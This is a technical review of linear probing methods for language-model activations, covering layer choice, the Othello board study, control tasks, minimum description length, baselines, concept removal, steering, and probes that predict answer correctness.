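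These theorems apply only to the last layer, as Lee and colleagues stress, whereas most probes read an earlier one. They also require concepts that show up in a single output word. Lying doesn't fit this requirement, because there is no list of word pairs that differ only in whether the speaker is lying. Nguyen and Leng (2025) set out to remove this restriction in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) offers a theory of why next-word training produces linear structure, but it also covers only the last layer.

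The case for a linear rule in middle layers therefore rests on experiments. Lee and colleagues list studies that found linear representations of truthfulness and honesty in LLaMA-2 models, and of deception and sycophancy in Claude 3 Sonnet. They also list failures to find such representations. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, researchers found linear representations of relations whose members often appear together in the training text, such as country and capital, but not of relations whose members appear together less often, such as company and chief executive.

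### What a linear rule offers

A second argument for a linear rule is that the model's later MLP layers can pick up in one step anything a linear probe can read, because each neuron starts by computing a weighted sum of the activation's entries. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, suggest that this may be why linear representations arise, though they leave a full explanation open.

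Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, prove a related result for networks of ReLU neurons, which output zero whenever their weighted sum is negative. If such a network treats two kinds of input as distinct features, a linear rule can separate their activations at some layer. But a linear rule can also separate inputs that the network doesn't treat as distinct features, because a later layer can discard the difference. A concept that a linear probe can read is therefore available to the model, but the model may not use it.

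Linear reading leaves room for many concepts. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) shows that the number of features that can be stored in a layer and read linearly can grow exponentially with the layer's number of neurons. Non-linear decoding can handle even more features, so a linear rule is still a limitation.

Linear probes also have few parameters. For an activation of 4,096 entries, a small neural network with 64 hidden units has 262,273 parameters, 64 times as many as a linear probe. When trained on a few thousand labelled texts, the network can overfit more easily, and it may compute the concept itself instead of reading it from the activation.

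The last attraction of a linear probe is that researchers can reuse its direction for interventions. This does not always work well, because the best direction for detecting a concept is often not the best one for changing the output. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that probe weights and intervention vectors are different kinds of mathematical object, even though software stores both as lists of the same length. Suppose we record the first entry of every activation in units ten times smaller, so that its values grow tenfold. An intervention vector must then grow tenfold in that entry, while a probe needs a tenth of the weight to give the same score. If both were $(1, 1)$ before, they are now $(10, 1)$ and $(0.1, 1)$, and their cosine similarity has fallen from 1 to about 0.2, although the model has not changed. Park and colleagues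 convert a probe direction into an intervention vector by multiplying it by the inverse covariance matrix of the model's output vectors, but this again applies to the last layer.

### A layer near the middle

Early layers have combined little information from different tokens, and the last layer only has to encode what determines the next token. The middle layers are therefore plausibly the best place to read a concept, and most of the evidence supports this. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested activations from every layer of several models on 32 tasks that involved classifying, clustering or ranking texts. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the final one. The average gain was between 2% and 16%, and the best layer was often about halfway through the model. The pattern also held for Mamba, which is not a transformer.

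Probes on large models gave similar results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on 113 datasets and found that the best layer on average was layer 20 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B and, by a slim margin, layer 16 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. Lee and colleagues report that probes and interventions for sentiment work best in the middle layers and worse in later ones, whereas probes for dates and places level off around the halfway point.

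A probe that reads one layer can pick up much of what earlier layers wrote, because information stays in the residual stream until a later layer removes it. For example, layer 16 still contains most of what layer 8 wrote. But it can't contain what layer 20 will add, and a concept may not be complete by the middle layers.

The studies above compare single layers with each other, and *Layer by Layer* compares them mainly with the last layer. They are good evidence for choosing the layer carefully, but they don't test whether two layers together beat the best single layer, or whether a direction learned at one layer still works at the next.

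### The last token

The argument for using the last token is that, in a GPT-type model, only its activation can reflect the whole text. In the sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney, or so my uncle believes", the activation at "Sydney" can't yet reflect that the claim is the uncle's, but the activation at the final full stop can. Kantamneni and colleagues read the last token of each prompt for this reason.

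The full stop may be a useful token to read. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) uses its activation because earlier studies had found that it captures the content of the preceding sentence. Reading one fixed position also gives a vector of the same size for texts of any length.

The last token's activation may not retain everything in the text, even though that token can attend to all of it. The model uses that position to predict what comes next, and details that don't help with the prediction may remain only at earlier tokens. In models such as BERT, every token can attend to the whole text, so this is not a reason to prefer the last one.

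### When the labels are wrong: the Othello board

The best-known test of the linear rule uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and a move flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps between two of the player's own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small 8-layer GPT model on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data contained only lists of moves such as "A4" and "H6", without the board or the rules. The model learned to propose legal moves with an error rate of 0.01%. When the researchers removed a quarter of all possible games from the training data, the error rate was still 0.02%, so memorised games could not explain the model's accuracy.

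Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe was wrong on at least 20% of squares at every layer, not much better than the error of about 27% for a linear probe on an untrained model. A small neural network with one hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%. They concluded that the model represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

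Nanda and colleagues labelled each disc "mine" or "yours", rather than "black" or "white", from the point of view of the player whose turn it was. The table shows the accuracy of the three kinds of probe in their study, each at its best layer.

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

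The labels matter so much because a linear probe cannot work out whether a disc is black from only whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let $m$ be 1 for a disc that is mine and −1 for one that is yours, and let $t$ be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. A disc is black exactly when $m$ and $t$ are equal. A linear probe with only these two quantities has the score $am + bt + c$, where a positive score means "black" and a negative one means "white". The scores for the two black cases, $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, add up to $2c$, so $c$ must be positive. The scores for the two white cases, $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, also add up to $2c$, so $c$ must be negative. No choice of weights can satisfy both conditions. A non-linear probe can separate black from white because it isn't limited to a weighted sum of $m$ and $t$.

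The 75% is also consistent with this account. About 53% of squares in the original study were empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 76% of the time.

The new labels might have suited the probe without being what the model itself used. To check, Nanda and colleagues changed the model's activations so that a disc switched owner, and compared its proposed moves with the legal moves on the altered board. With the activations unchanged, the proposals contained 2.72 errors on average. Adding the linear probe's direction reduced this to 0.10, slightly below the 0.12 that the original paper's more complicated method achieved with the non-linear probe. The researchers had to intervene at many layers, perhaps because the residual stream still contained earlier layers' information about the old board.

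In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) later trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. They used an unsupervised method to recover the board with up to 99% accuracy.

When a linear probe fails, the researcher may have looked for the wrong concept. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". It is a serious problem for abstract concepts because there is no set list of alternatives to test. A probe for "true" might fail in a model that separately represents "what most people would accept" and "whether this speaker is reliable".

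However, the same argument can make the hypothesis too easy to defend, because almost any concept becomes linear under some description if we can relabel it freely. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a model that stores the square of a distance, as Newton's law of gravity requires. We could call this a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. The Othello result is convincing mainly because both the probes and the interventions worked.

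### Do more flexible probes do better?

Othello researchers can generate as many labelled boards as they like. Probes for natural language usually have far fewer examples, and the linear rule works well there. Kantamneni and colleagues compared logistic regression with four alternatives on their 113 datasets, using at most 1,024 training examples each. One alternative was logistic regression on a compressed version of the activation. The other three were nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks, which can all draw curved or irregular boundaries. Logistic regression most often had the highest AUROC on test data, though neural networks might match it with a hundred times more labels.

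The same study tested probes on the output of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. Some features have a recognisable meaning, such as mentions of living rooms. Kantamneni and colleagues thought a probe restricted to the 16 or 128 most relevant features might do better when labels were scarce or noisy, because it would have less irrelevant detail to fit.

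They measured this by simulating a researcher who tries several methods and keeps the one with the best validation score. When they added sparse-autoencoder probes to the options, the simulated researcher chose one for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. The extra option also didn't help on average when data was scarce or classes were unbalanced. When some labels were wrong, logistic regression also did better than sparse-autoencoder probes in a direct comparison.

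These probes often did worse than plain logistic regression on out-of-distribution tests. The feature for living rooms detected the phrase in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.999, but this fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French, apparently because the feature had learned the English words.

An earlier study reported a small advantage for sparse-autoencoder probes, which Kantamneni and colleagues partly reproduced. The win rate of these probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6% when they could use features from all the tokens, but the competing probes still read only the last token. When both kinds of probe could use either one token or several, the sparse-autoencoder probes' win rate fell to 8.7%.

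### Concepts that need several directions

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) disputes the claim that every concept can be represented along a single line. Its best-known examples are the days of the week and the months of the year, whose representations in GPT2-small and Mistral 7B form circles. Yao and colleagues describe these as two-dimensional structures that no single direction can capture.

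Suppose the seven days lie evenly spaced around a circle. A direction that points from the centre towards Monday gives Monday a score of 1, but it gives Tuesday and Sunday the same score, 0.62, so telling them apart requires a second direction. A linear probe can still answer some questions about the day, such as whether it falls on a weekend, because a straight line can separate Saturday and Sunday from the other five days. But the days on one side of a straight line are always consecutive, so the probe can't pick out Monday, Wednesday and Friday.

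Lee and colleagues list further shapes, including spirals for numbers in addition problems and for the periodic table. These cases refute the strong version of the hypothesis. They are weaker evidence about truth or deception, which have no obvious cyclic order, though representing these concepts may still take more than one direction. Cho and colleagues' probes for correct answers needed nearly perpendicular directions on TruthfulQA and HaluEval. This could mean that correctness has several components, or that the probes had learned shortcuts.

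Categories with many members, such as "animal", raise a different difficulty because they have no natural opposite. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park et al. represent a category as a polytope, a many-cornered solid, and test the idea on more than 900 concepts. *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* challenges this work. Part of the evidence was that the directions of certain related concepts were at right angles, but Lee and colleagues note that even random directions are nearly at right angles in a space with thousands of dimensions.

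Word order is a problem for any theory in which an activation is just a sum of concepts. Under such a theory, "the actor will see the chef" and "the chef will see the actor" would have the same activation. Zhang and McCoy propose that the model binds each word to its role. In their scheme, each word has a vector $f$ and each role a vector $r$, and the sentence becomes

$$f_{\text{actor}}\,r_{\text{subject}}^\top + f_{\text{see}}\,r_{\text{verb}}^\top + f_{\text{chef}}\,r_{\text{object}}^\top,$$

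where each term is a grid of products. To recover the subject, one multiplies the sum by a vector $u$ chosen so that $r_{\text{subject}}\cdot u = 1$ and the other two roles give 0. Only $f_{\text{actor}}$ is left. This operation consists entirely of weighted sums, so a linear probe can perform it.

Zhang and McCoy fitted the scheme to the activations of Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B for sentences of this one form. It explained more than 60% of the variance, and linear probes derived from it performed about as well as probes trained in the usual way. If models work like this, "chef" adds one vector to the activation when it is the subject and a different one when it is the object, so a probe trained only on subjects could miss objects. Similarly, a deception probe trained only on cases in which the assistant lies might miss cases in which the user lies.

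## What does a high probe score show?

Suppose a probe tells teenage users from adults with 95% accuracy on conversations that played no part in its training. We might draw any of three conclusions, each stronger than the one before:

- The activations predict the label.
- The model computed the concept, which here means that it worked out the user's age from the conversation.
- The model uses the concept, so its replies would change if it took the user for an adult.

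A high score shows only that the probe can predict a concept, such as the user's age, from the model's activations. Teenagers may mention homework more often than adults, and the probe could use the activations' response to that word to predict age even if the model had not inferred the user's age. The model might also represent the user's age without its replies depending on it.

### How much a linear rule can fit

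A linear probe on activations of 4,096 entries has 4,097 adjustable numbers (the weights and the constant). It fits its training examples perfectly if it gives each positive example a score of 1 and each negative example a score of −1. Each example adds one linear equation, and 4,097 unknowns can satisfy up to 4,097 such equations if the activations are in general position. For activations with two entries, general position means that no three points lie on one line. A straight line can split three such points in any way, but it can't always do so with four. For example, it can't separate one pair of opposite corners of a square from the other pair, which is why a linear rule failed on black and white Othello discs.

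A linear probe can reach 100% accuracy on 2,000 training texts whose labels came from coin tosses. Its accuracy drops to about 50% on held-out texts, because nothing predicts their coin tosses. But testing on held-out texts doesn't reveal whether a probe has memorised something that recurs in the test data, such as which words go with which label.

### Random labels as a control

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces a way to measure this kind of memorisation. In the real task, a probe assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 part-of-speech tags, using activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it for every occurrence, so "run" might always be tagged as a preposition. Most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences, so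 a probe can do well on the control task by memorising each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes were almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the linear probe memorised least, so its score is the best evidence about ELMo. It still memorised a good deal. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that each word's identity is easier to read in the first layer, which would help a probe on both tasks.

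Researchers can adapt the control to other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will succeed when patched in elsewhere. Early activations succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. To rule this out, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers used for the main results beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 AUROC with a Llama model and 0.26 with a Qwen model.

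A probe can have low selectivity without being too flexible. The control task is based on the assumption that activations contain nothing about the random tags, but they do contain the word's identity, which determines its tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the same paper had suggested the opposite.

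### Does the activation hold more than the text?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, question whether it makes sense to ask how much information activations contain about a label. They measure this by the mutual information $I(T;R)$, the amount by which knowing the activations $R$ reduces uncertainty about the label $T$. Since the model computes $R$ from the sentence $S$ alone,

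$$I(T;R) \le I(T;S).$$

Processing a sentence can lose information about the label but can't add any. If no two sentences produce exactly the same activations, which is a mild assumption for long vectors of real numbers, we could in principle recover the sentence from its activations. The activations would then contain exactly as much information about the label as the sentence does, and we would know this without training a probe.

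On this view, it makes no difference whether a probe reads the label or learns the task itself, and researchers should use the most accurate probe they can. Pimentel and colleagues did this for a multilingual version of BERT in 11 languages, comparing its activations with fastText vectors, which represent each word without its context. BERT's activations gave more information than fastText about parts of speech in only five languages. They gave more about grammatical relations in all 11, but the gain was at most 12%.

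The usual reply is that probes measure how easy information is to read, rather than how much there is. An encrypted letter contains the same information as the original, but someone without the key can't read it. Similarly, the sentence "Bishkek is in Germany" determines its own truth value, but a classifier that knows no geography can't work it out. Pimentel and colleagues accept that a model may make information easier to extract, and that simple probes may show whether later layers could readily use it. They object that researchers had not defined ease of extraction rigorously.

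### Measuring ease by description length

Voita and Titov (2020) offer one definition in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. In their setup, a sender has the activations and their labels, while a receiver has only the activations. The sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe and it assigns probability $p$ to the correct label, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. A confident correct prediction takes almost no bits, and a fifty-fifty guess takes one.

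The receiver doesn't have the trained probe at the start, so its cost must count too. In the online code, the sender transmits a first block of labels without a probe, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ classes. Both sides then train the same probe on that block, use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. If $S$ is the number of blocks, the first block has $n$ labels and $p_i$ is the probability given by the probe that has trained on all the blocks before block $i$, the total is

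$$L = n\log_2 K + \sum_{i=2}^{S}\;\sum_{(x,y)\,\in\,\text{block } i}\log_2\frac{1}{p_i(y\mid x)},$$

where $x$ stands for the activations and $y$ for their labels.

Suppose a probe guesses on the first 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no labels, then gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 on each of the rest. Encoding the labels takes 100 bits for the first 100 and 0.152 bits for each of the other 900, for a total of 237 bits. With a second probe that guesses on the first 500 and then does equally well, the total is 576 bits. The second total is higher because that probe needs far more examples to reach the same accuracy.

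Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's real and random tags, using a neural network with two hidden layers as the probe. On ELMo's lowest layer, which represents words without context, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). But the random tags took 302 kilobits to send, compared with 173 for the real ones. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in 8 of 10 probe settings, but their description length was longer in all 10.

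Description length also separates trained from untrained models more clearly than accuracy does. When Voita and Titov replaced ELMo's weights above the lowest layer with random ones, the accuracy of a part-of-speech probe on the next layer fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the description length grew from 192 to 294 kilobits. Such comparisons help to show what training added, but not how much of the label a classifier could have learned from the words themselves.

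### Floors, ceilings and headroom

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares each probe score with what simpler information can achieve. Let $T$ be the quantity that the probe predicts, $I$ the full input to the model and $O$ some restricted description of that input, such as counts of its words. The floor is the best score possible from $O$, and the ceiling is the best score possible from $I$:

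$$\rho_O^2 = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T\mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}, \qquad \rho_I^2 = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T\mid I)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}.$$

$\mathrm{Var}(T\mid O)$ is the variance left in $T$ once we know $O$, so both quantities are values of $R^2$, the share of variance that a prediction explains. The headroom is the ceiling minus the floor, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

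$$\text{share of headroom} = \frac{\text{probe score}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}.$$

A value of 0 means the probe does no better than the restricted description, and 1 means it recovers everything the input makes available.

Garg tested the method on small transformers trained to combine the results of 32 scientific studies. Each model received every study's estimate and sampling variance. To weight the studies well, it also had to infer how much the true effects differed between studies, which the input did not state. The probe predicted the logarithm of the studies' total precision, which depends on that hidden quantity, and the floor came from the sampling variances alone. On a new kind of data with noisier studies, the probe's $R^2$ fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the new data contained less information about the target. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor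 rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the share of headroom recovered went from 0.78 to 0.82, which gives no sign that the models' representation had got worse.

In this case, headroom shrank because noisier evidence about the hidden quantity lowered the ceiling. It can also shrink if the target comes to depend less on the hidden quantity, which raises the floor.

For published probes on language models, Garg set the ceiling to 1 and set the floor with classifiers trained on short sequences of letters or words, without a language model. These classifiers had the same training data as the probes. The table shows $R^2$ for locations and accuracy for the other targets. Where it gives two probe scores, they are for a smaller and a larger Llama-2 model.

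| Target | Text alone | Probe | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.88, 0.91 | 0.70, 0.77 |
| Location of places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22, 0.36 | −0.17, 0.04 |
| Truth: trained on number comparisons, tested on translations | 0.49 | 0.97, 0.97 | 0.94, 0.94 |
| Truth: trained on cities and their negations, tested on negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96, 0.99 | 0.92, 0.98 |
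| User's gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| User's education | 0.97 | 0.96 | −0.24 |

How much a high probe score shows about truth depends heavily on the test data. On the two datasets of number comparisons, the text classifier scored 0.97 and 0.99 because the wording of the numbers is enough to predict the labels, so a high probe score on those datasets alone would be weak evidence. A high score is more convincing on statements about cities, where the text classifier scored 0.46, no better than chance. Transfer from number comparisons to Spanish–English translations is even more convincing, because cues about number words are useless for translations. The text classifier dropped to 0.49 on this test, while the published probes from *The Geometry of Truth* scored 0.97.

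The text classifier did much worse than chance on two other transfers. When trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements, it was wrong every time because its cues had reversed. The probe for the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 scored 0.07, so it had probably learned a similar cue, while the 70-billion-parameter model's probe scored 0.55. Garg compares the raw scores in such cases instead of computing a share of headroom.

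The probes for user attributes come from a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues, who reported that Llama-2-Chat's activations reveal a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Their probes scored between 0.94 and 0.98, and the text classifier between 0.92 and 0.98. The classifier did about as well when it saw only the user's messages. Language models wrote the conversations while playing users with given attributes, so the attributes were easy to see in the wording. The classifier scored between 0.76 and 0.90 when it was trained on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested on those written by Llama-2-Chat.

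This dataset can't show whether Llama-2-Chat has an internal picture of its user, because the floor of 0.97 leaves almost no room for a probe to score higher. The narrow range also makes the shares in the table unstable. A one-point difference in the probe's accuracy changes the share by about a third.

Even where there is plenty of headroom, the shares are approximate. They are too low if the true ceiling is below 1, and too high if a better text classifier could raise the floor. The floor also depends on what the researcher counts as simple information. For Othello, a floor based on who placed each disc, ignoring flips, reached 0.80. Linear probes scored 0.74 for black and white, which is below that floor, and 0.99 for "mine" and "yours".

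A probe that clearly beats a good baseline shows that the model has added information, either by computation or from knowledge it acquired in training. This is much better evidence that the model computed the concept than a high score alone, although the added information may only correlate with the concept. Beating the baseline is not yet evidence that the model uses the concept.

### When the probe is right and the model is wrong

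When a probe finds the right answer and the model gives a wrong one, the model's output scores may still contain the information needed to answer correctly. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives an example. Let the correct answer $Z$ be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and suppose that the final activation contains $Z$ exactly. The model's output scores are 0 for the answer "0" and $Z-2$ for the answer "1". The score for "1" is always negative, so the model always answers "0", which is wrong whenever $Z=1$. The probe is right every time. A classifier that read the model's output scores could do as well as the probe, because the score for "1" is −1 when $Z=1$ and −2 when $Z=0$.

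Ravulapalli and Chadha also tried this comparison on Pythia-1.4B, using a task where the model had to recall which of six tasks belonged to a given name. On 193 questions that the fully trained model got wrong, a probe on the final activation identified the right task 14.0% of the time, compared with 18.1% for a classifier on the output scores. The experiment was small, with only 20 training examples per class, but it provides no evidence that the output had lost information.

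### Removing a concept

To test whether a model uses a concept, researchers can remove it from the activations and see whether the model's output gets worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this for grammatical properties in BERT's last layer. They first trained a linear probe with direction $w$ and then removed that direction from every activation:

$$h' = h - \frac{w\cdot h}{w\cdot w}\,w.$$

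Since $w\cdot h'=0$, this probe now gives every example the same score. They trained a new probe on the changed activations, removed its direction too, and repeated this until a new probe did barely better than always guessing the most common class. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted words with about 94% accuracy.

| Property | Probe accuracy (guessing) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
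|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Removing part-of-speech information from BERT's activations damaged its word predictions far more than removing random directions did, which suggests that BERT relies on that information. The evidence for grammatical relations is weaker, because the method removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random also ruined the output. Phrase boundaries were easy for the probe to read, but removing them did no harm. Across the six properties, the probe's accuracy barely correlated with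 the damage from removal.

The result for phrase boundaries is limited because BERT could see the word it had to predict, whereas in training the word is usually hidden. With the word hidden, removing phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 points and removing phrase ends lowered it by 1.5, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for removing random directions. BERT may also have used the boundaries in earlier layers, and removing them at the last layer wouldn't reveal that.

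### Why removal can mislead

Removing a concept along a probe's direction works only if that direction represents the concept and nothing else. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe can rely on a correlated feature even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. The proof covers probes that maximise the margin, which is the distance from the dividing line to the nearest example. Logistic regression approaches the same solution if it trains long enough, without a penalty on large weights, on classes that a linear rule can separate.

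For example, suppose that $h_1$ represents the concept and $h_2$ represents something else, and that the model's output depends only on whether $h_2$ is positive. The training set has two examples with the concept, at $(1,1)$ and $(3,-1)$, and two without it, at $(-1,-1)$ and $(-3,1)$. The direction $(1,0)$ uses only $h_1$ and separates the classes with a margin of 1. The direction $(1,1)$ also separates them, with a margin of $\sqrt2\approx1.41$, so training selects it instead. Including $h_2$ increases the margin because $h_2$ has the same sign as $h_1$ in the two examples nearest the line $h_1=0$, which moves them farther from the boundary.

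Removing the direction $(1,1)$ moves the four examples to $(0,0)$, $(2,-2)$, $(0,0)$ and $(-2,2)$. The model can no longer classify two of them, because their $h_2$ is now 0. We would wrongly conclude from an amnesic test that the model had used the concept.

Kumar and colleagues found the same problem in real classifiers. In one experiment, the classifier decided whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "nobody" and "never". They trained the classifier only on data in which the concept never varied, so using it would not have improved predictions. Removing the concept should therefore have had no effect, but repeated removal eventually reduced the classifier to guessing whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for removal. Removing random directions is a poor control because they are unlikely to overlap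 with the correlated feature. Balancing the data so that the concept doesn't correlate with the task is a better safeguard, though a researcher may not know every relevant correlation.

### Steering along a direction

Researchers can also add a probe's direction to the activations, which is known as steering. Ravulapalli and Chadha steered the fully trained Pythia-1.4B on 271 questions that it had answered wrongly, adding a vector half as long as the activation. Steering towards the correct answer corrected 241 errors, and steering towards the probe's guess corrected 174. A random vector of the same length corrected only 21. The effect therefore depends on the direction, and later layers can respond to it. But such a large change may produce activations that never occur in normal use, so the result doesn't show that the unmodified model relies on the same direction.

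Failed steering is hard to interpret as well. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe could read one direction throughout layers 0 to 15 of Chameleon-7B, a model for text and images, but intervening along it worked mainly at layer 5. A researcher who steered only at layer 12 might wrongly conclude that the direction had no effect. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) studied errors by medical language models that a probe could detect. Adding a fixed direction did not correct the errors, but erasing it lowered the model's accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, so the direction was evidently involved in the model's computation.

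Part of the explanation may be that a probe's direction mixes features that affect the output with others that don't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used a sparse autoencoder to break down the direction of a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B into features. They compared the features the probe weighted most with the features the model's "True" or "False" answer was most sensitive to, and about 12% overlapped. Removing the shared features flipped between 13% and 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that only the probe weighted heavily flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The gap was narrower when they chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other. Removing shared features then flipped 12.2% of answers, and removing probe-only features flipped 8.5%. Removal also didn't make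 the model more truthful. In a test on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and 4 changed from "False" to "True".

*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricts probes to the directions with the largest effect on later layers. The restriction improved steering by a median of 118% for Gemma models, 57% for Qwen, 23% for Mistral and 17% for Llama, and the probes detected concepts almost as well as before.

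## Can a probe predict whether the model will answer correctly?

A probe can often predict whether a language model's answer will be right before the model has written any of it. The probe's training labels come from marking the model's own answers right or wrong. A system with such a probe could decline a question, or pass it to a stronger model, when the probe predicts a wrong answer. The probe's accuracy depends heavily on the kind of question, and it's often unclear whether the probe is detecting what this model knows or just how hard the question is.

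In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) sampled 30 of a model's answers to each question from TriviaQA, a large collection of quiz questions, and trained the model to predict the share it would get right. They called this prediction P(IK), for "I know". P(IK) is not a probe in the usual sense, because they adjusted all the model's weights.

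Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions. The same predictor scored 0.93 on arithmetic but 0.62 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Adding arithmetic, programming and story completion to the training data raised the GSM8K score to 0.75. The prediction also depended on information in the prompt. P(IK) for "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" rose from 18% to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question.

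### A direction learned from trivia

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, left the models' weights fixed and used the difference of means as their probe's direction. They tested six open Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each question, they saved the activation at the last token of the prompt, then let the model give its most likely answer. The positive examples were the questions the model got right.

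They chose which layer to probe in each model using 10,000 TriviaQA questions set aside for this purpose. Scores were poor in early layers and levelled off around the middle, though the best layer ranged from 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B to 76 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. They then trained the probe on different TriviaQA questions and tested it on five other datasets without retraining.

The researchers compared the probe with two alternatives. The first was a text-only predictor, a logistic regression on a vector that a separate OpenAI model computes from the question. It used the same training questions and labels as the probe, but not the answering model's activations. For the second, stated confidence, they asked the model for the percentage chance that it would answer correctly. The table shows the range of AUROC across the six models.

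| Test questions | Probe | Text-only predictor | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Arithmetic ("What is 5 plus 2?") | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
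| GSM8K word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

On TriviaQA, the text-only predictor beat the probe for five of the six models. A version with boosted decision trees beat the probe for all six, with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.90. A score of 0.8 on trivia is therefore no evidence that the activations add predictive information beyond the question's text. That evidence comes from the other datasets, where the probe beat the text-only predictor on birth years, cities and arithmetic for every model, and on medals for five of the six. The text-only predictor had presumably learned which trivia topics a model tends to get wrong, which is little help with cities or arithmetic.

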